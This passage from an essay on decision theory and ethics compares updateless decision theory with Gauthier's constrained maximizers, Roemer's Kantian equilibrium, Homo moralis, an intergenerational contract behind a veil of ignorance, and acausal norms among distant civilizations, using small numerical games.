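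A woman who was born rich and has always known it can pay 1 to give a poor stranger 3. If she freezes her current selfish values and becomes updateless, her prior contains no world where she is the poor one, so a policy of giving is worth −1 to her and she keeps the money. Suppose instead that she is Dai's third kind of agent and decides that letting her observations narrow her concern was a mistake. If she rewinds her values to before her first observation, she cares about the stranger as much as about herself, so giving is worth 3 − 1 = 2 and she gives.

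She might instead adopt a prior under which she could have been born poor. By the same calculation as in the coin game, she would then favour a rule of giving if her prior chance of being the rich one was below three quarters. But it isn't obvious that a child of other parents would have been her. Armstrong found that selfish agents paid different prices for the same coupon depending on what they counted as themselves, and her answer would also depend on what she counted as herself.

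UDT doesn't determine whether she should freeze or rewind her values. An AI of the third kind would decide by its current values and freeze them. Dai thinks a person could decide differently, by reflecting philosophically on whether their current values are correct. In a 2024 comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Dai was still undecided.

### Gauthier's bargainers

David Gauthier, discussed earlier as a forerunner of UDT, tried to derive morality from self-interest without a veil of ignorance, so his agents know who they are and what they have. They become "constrained maximizers", who pass up a gain to cooperate with other constrained maximizers on terms close to those they would have reached by rational bargaining. They pursue their own gain without this constraint when they deal with anyone else.

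This disposition benefits people if they can partly see what others are like. Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers and half are opportunists, who always do what is best for themselves at the time. In the giving game, two constrained maximizers recognize each other and give with probability *p*. A constrained maximizer mistakes an opportunist for another constrained maximizer, and gives, with probability *q*. Constrained maximizers then average *p* − *q*/2, and opportunists average 3*q*/2, so constrained maximizers do better if *p* is more than twice *q*. At *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, for example, they average 0.7 and opportunists average 0.3.

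Gauthier concludes that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. That doesn't follow in general. Someone might pay you a million dollars to take a pill that makes you burn a banknote whenever you hear a bell. You should take the pill, but burning the banknote afterwards gains you nothing. Gauthier's agents also keep to terms that nobody ever negotiated. You would have made countless agreements in some situation or other, so Gauthier has to explain why this one should bind you. UDT has a similar difficulty in choosing a prior, but it at least requires the agent to use its actual starting point, whatever that was.

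Ann and Bob would reject both veil rules if they bargained with full knowledge of their positions. The highest-average rule leaves Ann 39.5 worse off than if they each suit themselves, and the maximin rule leaves Bob 31.5 worse off. They could agree that Ann works 3 hours and Bob 12, which gives Ann 10.5 and Bob 63. Both gain, but Ann gets much less of the benefit.

People with nothing to offer do even worse. Gauthier rules out some ways of improving one's bargaining position by making others worse off, but this protects only those one wants to cooperate with. A constrained maximizer would have no reason to spare someone weaker if robbing them brought in more than cooperating with them. Severely disabled people, animals and future generations may be in that position. The theory also allows a skilled liar to get away with more than a clumsy one, since it is rational to be trustworthy only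 if others can tell when you are not.

Critics of Gauthier's theory object that even when it correctly forbids an act, it gives the wrong reason. If you beat up a homeless man for fun, the theory says your mistake is that people like you forgo the benefits of cooperation. Most people would say the beating is wrong because of what it does to him. Defenders can answer that Gauthier wanted a reason that would apply even to someone who doesn't care about the man, and that people who cooperate often come to care about one another. But other kinds of agents might not share that human tendency.

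UDT doesn't fill this gap. A selfish updateless agent helps someone powerless only if its prior gave it a chance of being in their place, or if its choice is linked to other choices that affect it. Otherwise, any concern for them has to be in its utility function already.

### Kantian economics

The economist John Roemer turned universalization into an equilibrium that doesn't require the players to be alike. In his Kantian equilibrium, no player would want everyone to multiply their contribution by the same factor. For Ann and Bob, this happens when Ann works 4 hours and Bob works 12. If both multiplied their hours by *m*, Ann would get 16*m* − 8*m*² and Bob would get 144*m* − 72*m*². Both expressions are highest at *m* = 1, so neither wants to scale both players' hours up or down.

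This outcome is Pareto-efficient, but it gives Bob 72 and Ann 8, and Ann would have had 9.5 if each had acted in their own interest. A UDT agent in Ann's position would therefore need a further reason to accept it. Roemer's definition links her hours to Bob's because the players it describes think that way, but nothing in the situation makes Bob's hours change when hers do.

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) considered people who universalize only to some extent. Let π(*x*, *y*) be the payoff from doing *x* when the other player does *y*. The person they call *Homo moralis* maximizes

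(1 − κ) × π(*x*, *y*) + κ × π(*x*, *x*).

The first part is the person's own payoff, and the second is what they would get if the other player acted the same way. The number κ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the second part. In the giving game, giving lowers π(*x*, *y*) by 1 whatever the other player does, and raises π(*x*, *x*) from 0 to 2. *Homo moralis* therefore gives if κ is above 1/3.

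The same threshold appeared in the similarity equilibrium, but there it applied to *b*, the probability that the other player would switch too. The difference matters in the stag hunt, where a shared stag is worth 5 to each hunter and a hare is worth 3. Suppose each agent below knows that the other hunter will hunt a hare. A UDT agent that sees no link between the two choices takes a hare. *Homo moralis* with κ = 0.7 values the stag at 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 and the hare at 3, so it hunts the stag alone and gets nothing. An altruist who cares about both hunters equally would take a hare, because hunting the stag alone helps nobody.

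*Homo moralis* is closer to Kant than a UDT agent is in this respect, because it asks what would happen if everyone acted as it does, even when it knows they won't. A UDT agent always takes into account what it expects others to do.

Alger and Weibull also asked which preferences would survive natural selection if people couldn't see one another's preferences. The answer depends on σ, the probability that someone of a very rare type meets another of the same type. Under fairly general conditions, *Homo moralis* with κ = σ is evolutionarily stable, and preferences that lead to different behaviour are not. In the giving game, for example, a rare giver among keepers gets 2 with probability σ and −1 otherwise, which averages 3σ − 1, so givers spread if σ is above 1/3. If people meet entirely at random, σ is 0 and selfishness is stable.

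This could help explain why people find universalizing arguments persuasive, since relatives and neighbours have often dealt mainly with one another. But the result concerns who meets whom, and would hold even for creatures that don't reason.

### A contract between generations

Rawls's veil of ignorance has a problem with people who don't exist yet. Suppose all the parties belong to one generation but don't know which. Their choice can't change whether earlier generations saved for them, and saving for later generations would only leave their own with less, so they would choose to save nothing.

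Gustafsson and Mogensen describe a further problem. The first generation can either use up everything and leave no descendants, or save so that a second generation can live much better than the first. The parties are not supposed to know which generation they belong to. But their own existence can't depend on what they are about to choose, so if they think their choice will cause the second generation to exist, they can work out that they are in the first, and they save nothing.

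Gustafsson and Mogensen solve both problems by changing how the parties understand their choice. In their version, agreeing on a principle is evidence that society follows it rather than a cause of society following it. The parties also follow EDT and assume that every generation complies with the principles of justice. Choosing a principle that requires saving is then evidence that earlier generations saved for them, so even entirely self-interested parties choose one. Parties who followed CDT would have no preference between principles, because their choice would have no effect.

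This resembles the giving game played in turn. The veil hides the parties' positions, and their choice is evidence of what others choose. But Gustafsson and Mogensen stipulate both conditions to work out what justice requires. People alive today know which generation they belong to and have little reason to think that their ancestors' savings depended on reasoning like theirs.

How much the parties should save depends on how they treat people who may never exist. In one of Gustafsson and Mogensen's examples, the first generation gets 5 if it doesn't save. If it saves, it gets 1, and there is a 50% chance that a second generation of the same size will exist and get 13.

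| How the parties assign probabilities | Value of saving | Value of not saving |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal chance of being in either generation** | (1 + 13)/2 = 7 | 5 |
| **Equal chance of each of the three possible positions** | (1 + 13 + 1)/3 = 5 | 5 |
| **By the chance of each outcome, then equally among the generations in it** | 1/2 × (1 + 13)/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 4 | 5 |

The second method corresponds to the thirder's answer in Sleeping Beauty and the third to the halfer's. Gustafsson and Mogensen reject the first two methods because these can lead to a series of choices that is certain to leave everyone worse off. In one case, the first method gives the only generation that will exist either 2 or 10, depending on chance, when another plan would have given it 3 or 11.

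That leaves the third method, under which the parties maximize the expected average well-being of everyone who ever lives. They wouldn't save in this example. Average utilitarianism has well-known drawbacks. For instance, it can make the case for having a child depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Gustafsson and Mogensen reply that self-interested parties wouldn't care about such objections, but acknowledge that the objections may still count against deriving justice from a contract like this one.

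An updateless agent would have to decide what it values, rather than how likely it is to be in each generation. If it cares about average well-being, saving is worth 4, so the agent doesn't save. If it cares about total well-being, saving is worth 1/2 × 14 + 1/2 × 1 = 7.5, so the agent saves.

### Norms among distant civilizations

*The Hour I First Believed*, which Alexander published on April Fools' Day and presented as speculation, extends the argument to all of reality. Superintelligent beings in separate universes can't contact one another, but they might predict one another well enough to agree to pursue a mixture of all their values. Strong members of this pact could give weak ones more influence than their strength alone would get them, for the same reason that an updateless agent pays Omega. The pact would maximize the total utility of everyone willing to join, which Alexander equates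 with the moral law as utilitarians understand it. But strong members have this reason only if their priors gave them a real chance of being weak, and a being that can't join gets only what the members choose to give it.

A more modest proposal, known as acausal normalcy, is that distant civilizations might each work out the same norms by asking what most of them could accept. They wouldn't need to simulate one another, since they could reason about one another in general terms. A result called Payor's lemma shows how such reasoning can avoid going round in circles. Let P be "every civilization follows the norm", and let Q be "if P is provable, then P is true". Suppose it is provable that every civilization follows the norm if Q is provable. The argument then runs as follows:

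1. If P is true, Q is true too, because Q only says that P holds under a certain condition.
2. So if P is provable, Q is provable.
3. If Q is provable, every civilization follows the norm, so P is true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together show that if P is provable, P is true. This is Q, so Q is now proved.
5. By step 3, every civilization follows the norm.

The proof works for any norm, including one that requires everyone to make paperclips, so something else has to select the norm. Supporters of the proposal suggest respect for boundaries, such as getting consent before entering someone's home or another civilization's territory. Cells, people, families and states all have boundaries, so the idea is simple and many kinds of beings could arrive at it. Supporters also think moral philosophers have long been doing something like this search for norms. But they don't expect such norms to be so compelling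 that advanced AI systems would automatically discover and obey them.

Many civilizations could think of the same norm without each having a reason to follow it. Some critics point out that an agent can count only on others whose decisions are linked to its own, and there may be few of them. In a very large universe, though, even a tiny fraction of agents could be a great many. Differences in power are a harder problem. A weak civilization gains a lot from a norm against invasion, while a strong one gains less and gives up more. Most civilizations would have some reason to accept the norm because they couldn't be sure that no one stronger exists, but there is no reason to expect this uncertainty to offset their differences in strength exactly. The norms they converged on might therefore favour the strong, and a selfish civilization that had always known it had no equal might have no reason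 to follow them.
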